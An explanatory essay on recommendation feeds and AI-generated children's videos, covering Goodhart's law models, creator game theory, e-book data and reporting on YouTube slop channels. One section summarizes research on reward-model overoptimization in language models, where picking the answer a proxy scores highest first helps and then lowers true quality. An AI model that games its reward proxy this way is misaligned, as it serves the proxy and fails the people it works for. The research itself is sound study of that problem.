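A feed selects from many candidates when it promotes the highest-scoring videos. A maker does the same by posting many versions of an idea and then copying the one with the most views. Simple mathematics shows the effect of increasing only the number of candidates.

Let a video's proxy score be P = V + E, where V is its value to the viewer and E is error, or everything else that affects the score, such as an eye-catching cover or a lucky trial. Suppose V and E are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

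The variances of independent quantities add, so P has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the highest of 100 scores averages 2.51 × √2, or 3.55. V and E contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average each accounts for half of the winning score, about 1.77. The same steps give the other rows of the table.

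| Number of variants | Winner's score | Winner's value | Winner's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 |

The winner's error is the amount by which its proxy score exceeds its value. Increasing the number of variants from 100 to 10,000 raises this error by 0.95, but it also raises the winner's value by 0.95, so the viewer gets a better video.

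*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule for normal distributions. If value (V) and scoring error (E) both average zero, a video that scores p has an average value of p × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)). With equal variances, that is p/2 regardless of the number of variants, so a video that scores 3.55 has an average value of about 1.77 whether it is the highest of 100 variants or of 10,000.

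In this model, more variants produce higher scores, and bigger gaps at those higher scores, but they don't change the gap at any given score. The claim that AI has widened the gap concerns videos with the same clicks and watch time as those of 2017. In the model, a larger number of variants can't make that claim true unless something about the videos or their errors also changes.

The viewer also gains only if the variants differ in value. If a maker posts the same video 100 times under different titles and covers, only E varies, so the winner has an error of 2.51 and the same V as every other copy. Accounts that test many covers on similar material, like those 张 described, are fairly close to this case. Sometimes the winning cover is the one that shows most clearly what the video contains, and then a high error does the viewer no harm.

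### How more choice can make the winner worse

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four types of Goodhart effect. The bell-curve example above is regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for a high score also selects for a high error. Any imperfect measure has this problem, but in that example the winner's value still goes up. It could go down in several ways.

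Bulk uploads may be worse on average than original videos. If 10,000 bulk videos with an average value of −2 instead of 0 are added to the 100 videos from the table, the highest-scoring bulk video scores 3.45 on average, almost the same as the 3.55 of the highest-scoring original. Its average value, however, is only 0.72. The feed's top pick is then a bulk video nearly half the time, and the top pick's average value falls from 1.77 to about 1.4. At any given score, a bulk video is worth 1 less on average than an original one.

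Makers can also change the error on purpose. Manheim and Garrabrant call this adversarial Goodhart, because people with goals of their own exploit the measure. They mention the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it. In the bell-curve model, suppose gaming tricks double the standard deviation of the error, so that its variance is 4. Value then accounts for only a fifth of a winning score, and the winner of 100 variants is worth 1.12 instead of 1.77. The winner of 10,000 is worth 1.72, so making a hundred times as many variants wouldn't quite make up for the tricks. Tricks that directly lower the video's value would do more damage.

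Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases where the usual link between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that gives false readings in winds stronger than it was designed for. Similarly, a long watch time may no longer indicate enjoyment when a looping video plays for an hour in a nursery where nobody is choosing what to watch. In causal Goodhart, the action of whoever is using the measure causes the problem. If a platform switches on autoplay, minutes watched go up without any viewer choosing to see more, so minutes become weaker evidence that people value the videos.

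The shape of the error's distribution also matters. Extreme values are extremely rare in a normal distribution but much more common in a heavy-tailed one, such as personal wealth, where one case can dwarf all the others. If the error has a much heavier tail than the video's value, an extremely high score almost always comes from a huge error, and the video itself is probably ordinary.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about selecting items by a score that is the sum of each item's value and an independent error. If the error's tail is heavy enough, raising the minimum score eventually brings the average value of the selected items back to the average of all items, so selecting by score is no better than selecting at random. If the error has light tails and value has no upper limit, the average value of the selected items rises without limit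 as the minimum score increases.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, modelled what happens as selection by an imperfect measure becomes stricter. They assumed that the goal has a maximum and that the measure's error follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution. The average goal value of the selected candidates rises at first, then drops sharply and ends up where it would have been with no selection. They estimate that even with a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, selecting fewer than about the top half of candidates can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995, and a feed picks a far smaller fraction of each day's uploads. But if the goal has a heavier tail than the error, because a few videos are worth vastly more than the rest, the highest scores are an excellent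 guide to a video's value.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender whose designers underestimated how much past recommendations change a user's taste. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the designers' measure and the user's real satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The version that did best on the measure scored 61,099 on it but only 986 on real satisfaction. The highest real satisfaction score of any version was 56,539. The simulation is very simple, and they don't offer it as strong evidence about real platforms.

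Their worst case drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. If the most harmful items also have the heaviest-tailed errors, strict selection can favour the most harmful items, and the damage has no limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this work to other ways error and goal can depend on each other. Shock content may somewhat resemble the worst case, since a handful of the crude superhero skits of 2017 drew far more views than the rest.

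None of this work measured the errors in a video feed. A completion rate can't exceed 100%, so its errors can't be extreme, but errors in total views can be, because the feed multiplies early luck by showing successful videos to more people. A maker who copies the most-viewed videos therefore probably faces heavier-tailed errors than a feed that ranks by completion rate.

### A measured rise and fall

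The best-known measurements of this effect come from research on language models. In 2022, Gao and colleagues had a language model write many answers to the same prompt and kept the one that scored highest on a reward model, which is software that predicts which answers people will prefer. Because people's judgements are expensive to collect, they used a large reward model instead of people to supply the "gold" score, and trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgements.

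As the number of answers grew, the gold score of the chosen answer first rose and then fell. The formula Gao and colleagues wrote for this curve after testing up to 1,000 answers correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. Regressional Goodhart can't produce a fall in the bell-curve model, so they attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which heavy selection turns up answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

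*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later reported a similar pattern in training methods that have no separate reward model. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed, so heavy tails probably don't explain the fall in such systems. They add that error and value are probably not independent in practice.

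*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives how much selection a given amount of feedback can support. The gain grows roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons that the proxy learned from and K measures how strongly the system optimizes. In tests with a large reward model as the judge, this formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results. The paper compares the process to picking from a series of draws from a normal distribution with noisy feedback, much like the best-of-n table above.

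When a system picks the best of n answers, K is close to log n − 1. For extra answers to keep helping, the number of comparisons therefore has to grow roughly in proportion to n. If feeds work in a similar way, extra uploads would stop improving the videos that get picked once trial views ran short. That supports Zou and Xu's focus on information per video, though the formula only limits the gain and doesn't by itself predict a decline. The two settings also differ because video makers can manipulate the proxy deliberately, which Gao and colleagues noted their models weren't capable enough to do.

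### What platforms can do besides run trials

The c in Zou and Xu's formula isn't fixed, because a platform learns more from a trial that reaches the right people. Wang, Jiao and colleagues stopped showing a new video to viewers who seemed much less likely to enjoy it than its average viewer. Trial impressions fell by 20%, but the number of videos the main system could recommend rose by 10%. Jaspal, Dalwani and Ramineni (2025) used *SocRipple* at Meta to show new videos first to the creator's social connections and then to people similar to those who responded. Distribution of new videos rose by 36% with no loss of engagement. Neither improvement would offset a tenfold increase in uploads.

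Platforms can also screen a video by its content before anyone watches it. According to Instagram's *Helping Creators Find New Audiences*, the platform gives a trial audience only to reels that are original, have no visible watermark and comply with its guidelines. Screening reduces N, the number of uploads that need trials. It also weakens Zou and Xu's assumption that viewers' attention is the only source of information about quality.

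In the bell-curve model, a good screener adds a second measurement of each video. If its errors are as large as the first measurement's and independent of them, and the feed ranks by the average of the two measurements, the top-ranked video of 10,000 has a value of 3.14 instead of 2.72, and the error in its score falls from 2.72 to 1.57. But makers can also tune their videos to the screener, and then its errors are no longer independent.

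Zou and Xu reply that a machine can tell whether a video is acceptable but not how good it is, and that screening every upload costs money. They also argue that blocking mass producers requires stricter entry rules, which make it harder to find new talent. They cite a science fiction magazine that blocked more than 500 machine-generated submissions in the first 20 days of February 2023 and then closed to all submissions because its editors couldn't keep up. Their objection is strongest for ranking excellent videos against each other, but a feed with far too many uploads would gain a good deal from removing the worst.

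Removing near-duplicates also reduces N. In the best-of-n model, it weakens the assumption that every upload is an independent draw. If 10,000 uploads are 100 ideas with 100 near-copies each, removing the copies leaves 100 candidates, and makers can no longer find a winner by changing only the cover. How well this works depends on what counts as a copy, because a generator can redraw the same nursery rhyme with a different animal in every version.

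A feed can also use a channel's record, which the models above ignore by treating every upload as if it came from an unknown channel. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest type to beat, because Bayes' theorem can correct for it. In the bulk-video example, a feed that knows which channels post in bulk can require their videos to score 2 points more than others, which exactly cancels the difference in average value. In Zou and Xu's Bayes example, the 0.05% figure would apply only to unknown channels, and the share of good videos from established channels could stay at 5% or more.

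Many feeds start by assuming that a new item has a 50% chance of success, according to *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Zhao, 2026). In an experiment on thumbnails at the games company Roblox, a more realistic starting assumption reduced wasted impressions and increased the share of impressions that led to people playing.

YouTube tells creators that it judges each video on fresh data, so one failed experiment needn't hurt a channel, but that frequently uploading videos that viewers don't respond to can hurt it over time. A mass producer can respond by opening new channels. If the platform then becomes wary of all new channels, honest newcomers suffer too. A channel's record is also based on the same clicks and watch time used to test each new video. It can reveal that a channel's videos bore people, but a channel that uses effective tricks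 in every video will have a good record.

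## Whether cheaper production favours quality or tricks

Video makers use tricks to game recommendation algorithms when tricks bring in views for less time and money than good work does. Generative AI has reduced the time and money needed for both. A teacher can now animate a correct explanation of the tides in an afternoon, but someone who doesn't understand them can publish a wrong one in minutes. Several researchers have used game theory to work out which kind of video makers would choose when all of them face the same choice.

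### A contest between quality and tricks

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who each make one video and decide how much quality and how many tricks to put into it. Both raise engagement, but tricks make the video worse for the viewer. The feed recommends the video with the highest engagement among those worth at least as much to the viewer as doing something else.

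The simplest version uses three linear formulas:

engagement = quality + tricks

cost = quality + γ × tricks

value to the viewer = quality − tricks/t + α

Here γ is the cost of a unit of tricks when a unit of quality costs 1. It is always below 1, so tricks are the cheaper way to raise engagement. The viewer's tolerance for tricks is t, and the value of a video that took no effort is α. Doing something else has a value of zero.

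A viewer therefore stays only if quality is at least tricks/t − α. With t = 1 and α = 0.5, a video with two units of tricks needs 1.5 units of quality to keep the viewer. For a very tolerant viewer with t = 10, the same tricks do only 0.2 units of harm, which is less than α, so the video needs no quality.

Immorlica and colleagues prove that if all viewers are equally tolerant of tricks and tricks cost something, a video with more tricks never has less quality than one with fewer. For example, a maker who wants a more sensational cover has to make a better video.

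They checked this against a survey of 1,730 Twitter users about tweets from their own feeds. They counted an angry tone as a trick and measured quality by the number of likes. Angrier tweets had slightly more likes, with a correlation of 0.13 in the ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. However, likes are a form of engagement, so the result may only mean that anger attracts likes.

### Why cheaper tricks can raise quality

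Their most surprising theorem is that, if all viewers are equally tolerant of tricks, the average quality of what people watch falls as tricks become more expensive. Competition pushes creators to add tricks until viewers are barely willing to stay, and each further trick then needs more quality to offset it. Creators can spend their whole budget on that quality if tricks are free, but have less left for it if tricks cost money.

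The table applies the formulas to two creators competing for one viewer, with t = 1 and α = 0.5. Winning the viewer is worth 1 to a creator. The figures are averages for the video the viewer watches.

| Cost of tricks (γ) | Quality | Tricks | Engagement | Value to the viewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.77 | 1.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 1.62 | below 0.001 |
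| 0 | 0.67 | 1.17 | 1.83 | 0 |

As tricks become easier in this example, quality rises fivefold and engagement more than doubles, but the extra tricks cancel out the gain in quality, and the video's value to the viewer falls to zero. The average gap between engagement and value to the viewer therefore widens. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms could raise quality by publishing their ranking formulas, which would make gaming easier. In this example, doing so would raise quality but leave the viewer slightly worse off.

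At a given level of engagement, the cost of tricks does not change a video's mix of quality and tricks or its value to the viewer. In every row of the table, a video with an engagement of 1 has 0.25 units of quality and 0.75 units of tricks, and is worth zero to the viewer. Cheaper tricks only make high-engagement videos more common, much as picking from more variants did in the bell-curve model.

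The general version of the theorem covers the case where AI halves the cost of both quality and tricks. Starting from γ = 0.1, the watched video's quality rises from 0.56 to 1.17 and its tricks from 1.06 to 1.67, while its value to the viewer stays near zero. If AI halves only the cost of quality, quality rises to 1.03 and tricks to 1.53, and the value again stays near zero. Creators use any saving to compete harder for the recommendation, so with viewers who would otherwise leave, it matters little whether AI helps good work or tricks more.

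If the feed instead picked at random from the videos that viewers would accept, neither quality nor tricks would help a creator win, so creators would put no effort into either. The viewer would get a value of 0.5. Immorlica and colleagues prove that when viewers are equally tolerant, ranking by engagement is always worse for them than random choice if α is above zero. If α is zero or less, both methods give viewers nothing. The result therefore depends on effortless videos being worth watching, which is hard to believe of a random YouTube upload.

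The results change when viewers differ in tolerance. In a version of the model based on watch time, the paper constructs cases with two kinds of viewer where engagement ranking does better than random choice, and others where it does worse. It does better when the two kinds are fairly similar.

Differences in viewers' tolerance for tricks can also undo the benefit of free tricks. If viewers fall into ten groups with very different tolerances, the average quality they watch can be 0.1 or less, compared with 0.67 if the feed could rank by quality directly, because each creator aims at one group and won't spend more than that group is worth. With enough groups, ranking by engagement can produce less engagement than ranking by quality would.

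### Viewers who don't leave

In this model, a video's value can't fall below zero because viewers can leave. This requires viewers to know what a video is worth to them before they watch, and the feed must have that information too. Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge that real viewers can't always judge this in advance. Toddlers are an extreme case, since they don't weigh a video against an hour with building blocks and may keep watching because it is bright and loud.

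A toddler can sit through a frightening video and then be unable to sleep. A very large t doesn't describe such a viewer, because it means both that tricks don't drive the viewer away and that they do the viewer little harm.

A better way to adapt the model is to keep t at 1 and remove the option to leave. Creators then invest only in tricks, the cheaper source of engagement. With two creators and γ = 0.1, the winning video has 6.7 units of tricks on average and no quality, and its value to the child is −6.2. If AI halves the cost of tricks, the value falls to −12.8. Halving the cost of quality instead changes nothing, because a unit of quality would still cost five times as much as a unit of tricks. Creators would switch to quality only if it became the cheaper way to hold a child's attention.

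Real children are somewhere in between. They abandon videos that bore them, but a boring video isn't necessarily a bad one. Parents can stand in for the viewer who leaves by turning off bad videos, but only if they are paying enough attention to notice them.

### Makers with thousands of uploads

The model also allows each creator only one video, though there can be any number of creators. When tricks are free, going from two creators to 1,000 lowers the average upload's quality from 0.5 to 0.001, but it lowers the quality of the watched video by only a quarter, from 0.67 to 0.50. The watched video stays much better than the average upload because the model gives the feed every video's exact engagement, so the feed never has to test videos on viewers.

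One maker with 1,000 videos behaves differently from 1,000 makers with one each, because a maker gains nothing by competing with their own uploads. If the feed always recommends the best video, a weaker upload from the same maker does not help them. Bulk posting is useful only when success depends partly on luck, which the model does not include.

When a video's success depends partly on luck, makers have to choose between spending an hour checking a video and spending it making another. If labour is the main cost, then at the speeds Zou and Xu reported for their own studio, a checked explainer has to earn four to seven times as much as an unchecked one before checking pays. A channel that schools recommend might manage that, but it is much harder for a faceless channel, whose maker is anonymous and never appears on screen, if its viewers are too young to spot mistakes.

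### Models in which AI lowers costs

More recent models include AI directly, but differ on what it makes cheaper.

Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, study rules that require creators to disclose their use of AI. In their model, a creator can make one video by hand, with a quality of 1, or use AI at a fraction of the cost. The AI video may be better or worse than the handmade one. Viewers value it less if they see an AI label, and how much less depends on the subject. Without a disclosure rule, the platform relies on a detector that is sometimes wrong.

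In their charts, Wu and colleagues assume that the platform keeps 30% of revenue, a handmade video costs 0.5, and the detector is right 60% of the time. If AI cuts the cost by 80% and produces a quality of 0.8, switching to AI saves a creator 0.4 and loses only 0.14 in revenue, before any discount for labels. About 77% of creators switch, and average quality falls from 1 to 0.85. If the platform requires disclosure and sets the most profitable penalty for hiding AI use, only 46% use AI, and average quality recovers to 0.91.

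In the model, disclosure lowers average quality when AI videos are better than handmade ones, because it discourages the better method. It always reduces creators' total profit, and the platform gains from requiring disclosure only when AI's quality and cost savings are both moderate. The model gives a clear reason why creators would adopt a worse technology, but it assumes that every creator who uses AI gets the same quality from it, so nobody can improve an AI video by taking more care.

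*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) assumes that AI content costs nothing to make and handmade content has a fixed cost. In its model, the drawback of AI is that creators can't control its output precisely. If they ask for a dog playing with a tennis ball, the generator produces some breeds and styles too often and others too rarely. Popular types become overcrowded, while people with less common tastes find little to watch.

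In one example, half the audience wants one type of content and half wants another, and a handmade item costs as much to make as an item typically earns. Some creators keep working by hand if the type the generator makes less often is under about 14% of its output, but above that everyone uses AI. A better generator therefore removes the reason to work by hand, though it also leaves fewer tastes unserved. The platform can bring back some handmade work, without having to detect AI, by paying a bonus for any item that earns more than a set amount.

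Chaimanowong deliberately leaves out people who use AI as an assistant and put real effort into the result. Those are the people optimists have in mind, so the model can't be used to tell whether they would outnumber careless users.

*Content Creation with Spillovers* (Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2026) starts from the more hopeful assumption that effort is as hard for creators as before but achieves more, because AI tools draw on what other creators have published. In one example, the quality of a creator's content equals the creator's effort multiplied by the sum of personal ability and the help from others' work. With invented values of 0.4 for ability and up to 0.3 for help, full effort produces a quality of 0.4 if the others are idle and 0.7 if they work hard.

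But a careful creator's work also helps rivals, who may then make less effort. Ohayon and colleagues show that there may be no stable outcome if the best video gets all the attention, or if attention is divided in proportion to quality. Stability returns if the platform caps each creator's share and rewards each creator for their own quality, regardless of how others perform. Whether AI raises quality therefore depends on how the platform distributes attention. However, in this example, a creator who makes no effort produces nothing of any quality. Today's video generators can turn a single sentence into a watchable video, so the model fits skilled creators better than mass producers.

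*Strategic Content Creation with GenAI* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) presents a related model in which the platform runs its own AI, which learns from creators' work and competes with them for viewers. Creators with a large share of the audience have the most reason to withhold their work, so the platform may have to pay them part of its AI revenue to keep getting good material.

None of these models includes tricks for gaming the algorithm. Wu and colleagues, for example, assume that engagement rises with quality, so in their model a video can't do well by being bad for its viewer. The models can predict whether average quality rises or falls, but not whether clicks and watch time have become a worse guide to quality.

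### Two ways to count the cost of care

Both sides of the argument can cite falling costs. Suppose a children's video used to cost $300 to animate and $30 to check for accuracy and suitability (these numbers are also invented). Checking then raised the total cost by only 10%, to $330. If AI cuts the animation cost to $2, a checked video costs $32, 16 times as much as an unchecked one.

Optimists can point to the drop from $330 to $32, which lets many people who know a subject well pay for animation they could never afford before. Makers who already took care can also produce far more. Chaimanowong cites a 2024 paper by Yan, Chen and Raghunathan, who argue that AI lets creators concentrate on ideas instead of execution. If they are right, whether AI widens the lead of the most skilled creators depends on whether their skill is in ideas or execution. A gifted teacher who can't draw would benefit,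 while a gifted animator with nothing to teach would lose an advantage.

Pessimists worry that if checked and unchecked videos earn the same from the feed, a maker who skips the checks can post 16 videos for the cost of one checked video. Chaimanowong cites Yuan and colleagues, who argue that unless platforms charge for AI use, mass adoption by low-quality creators will drive high-quality ones away. Even makers who dislike AI may have little choice, since Li and Banks suggest that refusing to use it could be "economically untenable" for people who depend on visibility.

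The optimists' figure matters more where care brings in extra viewers or loyalty, because lower costs then let more of the careful makers earn a living. Repair tutorials are an example, since adults who look for one will find out whether the advice works. The pessimists' figure matters more where viewers and the feed can't detect care, as with songs for three-year-olds, who won't find out whether a song got the traffic lights right.

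### What happened to books

The book market offers evidence of both effects. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) studied a sample of more than 333,000 e-books, representing about 10 million released on Amazon between 2020 and 2025. Monthly releases rose from about 120,000 in late 2022 to about 300,000 in late 2025, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*. Reimers and Waldfogel measured quality by the number of people who had rated each book, adjusted for how long it had been on sale.

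Average quality fell, but the top 100 new books per month in each category were as good as before, and the next thousand were better. As in the bell-curve model, having more candidates improves the best of them, which can offset a lower average.

Reimers and Waldfogel's study of books gives some support to both optimists and pessimists. Authors who had started before the AI boom published more good books than they used to, but most of what new authors published was of low quality. A later version of the study, which used AI detection, found that more than half of the books released in 2025 contained AI text and that these books were of lower quality. Most of the difference came from which authors used AI rather than from AI's effect on a given author's work. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books increased the benefit readers got from the market, beyond what they paid, by 7% in 2025.

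For adults choosing books, the extra good work seems to have outweighed the extra bad work. Video for small children could easily turn out differently. Book buyers can read reviews and a sample first, and can give up after a chapter, so they are fairly similar to the viewers in the model by Immorlica and colleagues. The number of ratings is also a proxy, because it counts how many people read a book and cared enough to rate it, and a book with a misleading cover could still get many ratings.

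### Data that would settle the question

A similar study of video would follow the same channels from before they adopted AI and record the hours of human work spent on each upload. The optimists are right if careful makers account for most of the growth in viewing and still spend about as long checking each video, while the pessimists are right if the growth comes mainly from new channels that check almost nothing.

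The study would also need a measure of value that isn't based on clicks or watch time. Teachers could rate videos without knowing how they were made, and researchers could then compare careful and careless videos with similar watch times. *Why Slop Matters* (2026) calls for experiments on what people label as slop and for datasets to help identify it automatically. These would help with videos for adults, but researchers couldn't tell from adults' labels whether a toddler would stop watching.

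An experiment could test whether factual errors affect how long children watch a video. Researchers would make two versions of the same children's song, one correct and one with several wrong facts, and show each child one of them at random. If children watched both for equally long, a feed that ranks by watch time would give makers no reason to check their facts. Repeating the test with a parent in the room would show how often an adult stops the incorrect version. YouTube could run the experiment with millions of viewers, but a university laboratory could get a first answer with a few hundred.

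## AI-generated videos for young children on YouTube

Most of the evidence about AI videos for young children comes from reporters, who have scrolled through YouTube's recommendations, counted channels' uploads and shown examples to specialists. A few academics have collected videos more systematically. The results seem at first to conflict. The New York Times repeatedly found AI clips in the feeds it opened, while two researchers in Brazil found that most AI videos for children drew few views.

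### Where the 40% figure comes from

The New York Times published its investigation in February 2026. According to Lajka's *How generated AI videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed*, the newspaper spent several weeks playing videos from popular children's channels such as CoComelon, *Bluey* and Ms. Rachel in a private browser, at different times of day. After each video, it scrolled through YouTube's recommended Shorts in 15-minute sessions, reviewing more than 1,000 in all. To decide which videos had AI-generated visuals, it looked for YouTube's synthetic content label and for visual errors, and used an AI detector as a further check.

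Many of the recommended clips claimed to teach toddlers letters and animals, and many had millions of views. In one version of "Old MacDonald Had a Farm", a horse with two arms and four legs hatches from an egg. None of the clips ran longer than about 30 seconds, and most had no coherent story.

In one 15-minute session after CoComelon's "Wheels on the Bus", more than 40% of the recommended videos appeared to contain AI-generated visuals. People now often quote that number as if it described YouTube's recommendations to children in general. Rachel Franz of the children's advocacy group Fairplay said in the Brookings Institution webinar *Behind the Screen* (2026) that 40% of the videos recommended after popular preschool shows contained AI content, according to the transcript. Landymore, in *YouTube Filling With Horrifying AI Slop for Children*, mentioned the single session but concluded that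 the algorithm favoured AI "seemingly by default".

One session can't support either reading. Lajka gives no percentage for the 1,000 videos together, and doesn't say how many videos that session contained or whether it was typical. A 15-minute session could fit about 30 half-minute videos, so "more than 40%" might mean 13 of them. If the true share were 25%, a session of 30 videos would include 13 or more AI videos only about 2% of the time. But 1,000 videos would fill about 33 such sessions, and the chance that at least one of them included 13 or more would be about even. Real feeds also tend to serve similar videos in runs, which makes extreme sessions more common. The true share could be well below 40%, or above it if the other sessions had a higher share of AI videos.

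The count also includes every video with AI visuals, regardless of quality. A private browser starts without a viewing history, so its feed may differ substantially from that of a child who has watched *Bluey* for a year.

Some evidence comes from videos that children have actually watched. Allison Sims, a mother in Texas, found AI-generated Shorts in the watch history of her two-year-old, who had worked out how to scroll. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan, runs a laboratory that asks parents for links to the YouTube videos their toddlers have watched, then rates the videos for quality. Radesky told the Brookings Institution webinar that nonsensical AI videos had begun to appear among them. Collecting these links measures exposure much better than using a private browser, but Radesky did not say how common the AI videos were.

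Most of this concerns the main YouTube site, which many families use for children's videos. The Times also found realistic AI videos on YouTube Kids, the separate app for children. YouTube says it limits AI content there to a small set of high-quality channels (Tubefilter, *200 experts tell YouTube to stop recommending AI slop to kids*, 2026).

### One channel, 10,000 videos

In March 2026 the news site The 74 and the magazine Mother Jones published Sullivan's investigation. By then JoJoFunland, the channel behind the car song with the wrong traffic lights, had posted more than 10,000 videos in seven months, or about 50 a day. Sesame Street had posted about 3,900 in its 20 years on YouTube, or roughly one every two days.

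Sullivan describes several videos that show small children doing dangerous things. In the car song, the two children ride without seatbelts and later walk in the middle of a road with cars moving behind them. In other videos, a baby swallows whole grapes, which can choke an infant, and eats honey, which can cause infant botulism. A teacher eats raw elderberries, which are toxic until cooked.

Other videos contain errors in the material they are meant to teach. One about vowels shows consonants. A song about the 50 US states has subtitles such as "Conmecticut" and "Ribio Island", and a video about the continents shows a compass with more than four points. The errors sometimes start only halfway through, so a parent who checks the first few seconds can miss them.

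Sullivan collected examples, many of them with help from Carla Engelbrecht, and did not draw a sample, so the investigation shows that such videos exist and that one channel can produce them very quickly, but not how often children see them. None of the videos Sullivan reviewed was on YouTube Kids. The car song was far more popular than most of its channel's videos.

### Most of the videos draw few views

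In *Slop for Kids*, Mintz and Bozzi (2025) tried to study ordinary AI videos for children as well as the notorious ones. They used YouTube's data service to search in English and Portuguese for videos from 2022 to 2024 that mentioned both AI and children. The searches returned 9,277 English videos and 7,624 Portuguese ones, most of them irrelevant to the study.

They narrowed these down using YouTube's "made for kids" marker and its video categories, and dropped videos with very few views. That left 382 videos in English and 140 in Portuguese. Both researchers independently reviewed every video and discussed the ones they disagreed on. They ended up with 194 AI-generated children's videos in English and 34 in Portuguese.

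The median video had around 2,500 views in both languages. Mintz and Bozzi had already removed the least-watched videos, so the typical AI video for children probably had fewer. One Portuguese nursery rhyme, "Boi da cara preta", however, had 39 million views, which alone brings the average for the 34 Portuguese videos to at least 1.1 million. It is the second most viewed video on its channel and looks quite different from the others there. Mintz and Bozzi wonder whether the AI visuals helped it spread, but one video on a channel with another very popular video isn't enough evidence to tell.

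The sample has some serious gaps. A search for videos that mention AI misses makers who don't disclose that they use it, and they may reach the most toddlers. The sample period also ends before cheap video models with sound arrived in 2025. Mintz and Bozzi had to judge by eye which videos counted as AI-generated. They describe this as a matter of degree, since some videos had only an AI background.

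However, newer channels show the same pattern. Engelbrecht's *5 Kinds of "Educational" AI Slop to Watch Out For* lists the totals for four channels that started in August 2025. The averages in the last column are calculated from those totals.

| Channel | Videos | Total views | Average views per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| JoJoFunland | 7,770 | 3.1 million | about 400 |
| Animals Tots | 7,860 | 2.3 million | about 290 |
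| LalaloonyTV | 4,053 | 1.5 million | about 370 |
| Bright Tunes | 3,463 | 680,000 | about 200 |

Together the four channels had posted 23,146 videos and drawn about 7.6 million views. Another AI video that Engelbrecht describes, "Baby Anna and Dinosaur at the Window", drew nearly 21 million views in two weeks.

One would expect this from a business that makes many cheap attempts. At the illustrative rate of $0.05 per thousand views, a video with 2,500 views earns about 12 cents, and one with 39 million earns $1,950. A maker who spends $2.10 on each clip would break even if about one clip in a thousand did as well as the Portuguese nursery rhyme and the rest failed. That success rate may not be realistic. JoJoFunland's first 7,770 videos together had fewer than a tenth of the rhyme's views.

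A feed can also be full of AI videos even if the typical AI video gets few views. Mintz and Bozzi counted every upload once, regardless of views, whereas the Times counted the videos YouTube recommended, and YouTube recommends successful videos far more often. If 990 of 1,000 AI videos get 2,500 views each and the other ten get five million each, the median is 2,500, but those ten account for about 95% of all views. Someone scrolling through the feed would mostly see those ten.

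Mintz and Bozzi's result suggests that YouTube showed most of these videos to very few people, which weakens the common argument that children must be watching huge amounts of slop because makers upload so much of it. Upload counts like JoJoFunland's 10,000 are evidence of how cheap the videos are to make. The quality of what children see depends on whether the few videos that succeed are better or worse than the rest.

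### What is wrong with the videos

Some AI videos for children have no obvious faults. Mintz and Bozzi found mostly nursery rhymes and lullabies with AI pictures, along with story adaptations, alphabet and astronomy lessons, and religious videos for Christian and Muslim families. The Times found some clips smooth enough to escape notice.

Engelbrecht looked for bad videos by searching YouTube for phrases a parent might type, such as "alphabet songs for toddlers", and watching any slop that appeared. YouTube then recommended more each day. This method finds bad videos efficiently, but it can't measure how common they are, because her viewing trained the feed to show them.

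She sorts what she found into five types. "More is More" slop comes from channels like the four in the table, which post thousands of colourful, mostly meaningless videos. "CocoFelon" slop copies characters children already know. One channel distorted the colours and stretched the frames of CoComelon's bus song, presumably to get past copyright detection, and drew 3.1 million views. The dinosaur video is also of this type because its dinosaurs are dressed as the Joker and Captain America.

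"Confidently Wrong" slop looks expensive to make but teaches nonsense. In an alphabet video with Pixar-like lighting and textures, the writing on a train is a jumble of shapes that only resemble letters. "Fever Dream" slop has unpleasant, physically wrong images, such as a baby who bites into an apple and oozes red liquid from the mouth, or a cow with five legs. The last type, "You Can't Unsee This", covers content that no adult would knowingly show a toddler. In one alphabet video, J is for jelly, and a woman pulls a banknote out of jelly with her teeth.

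The jelly video had only 790 views. Engelbrecht found the same footage in other alphabet videos and concluded that it was a stock clip. If so, the mistake was the choice of clip, which was probably made by software that matched the word "jelly". Someone watching the video once before posting it would have caught that mistake, but a better video generator wouldn't have prevented it.

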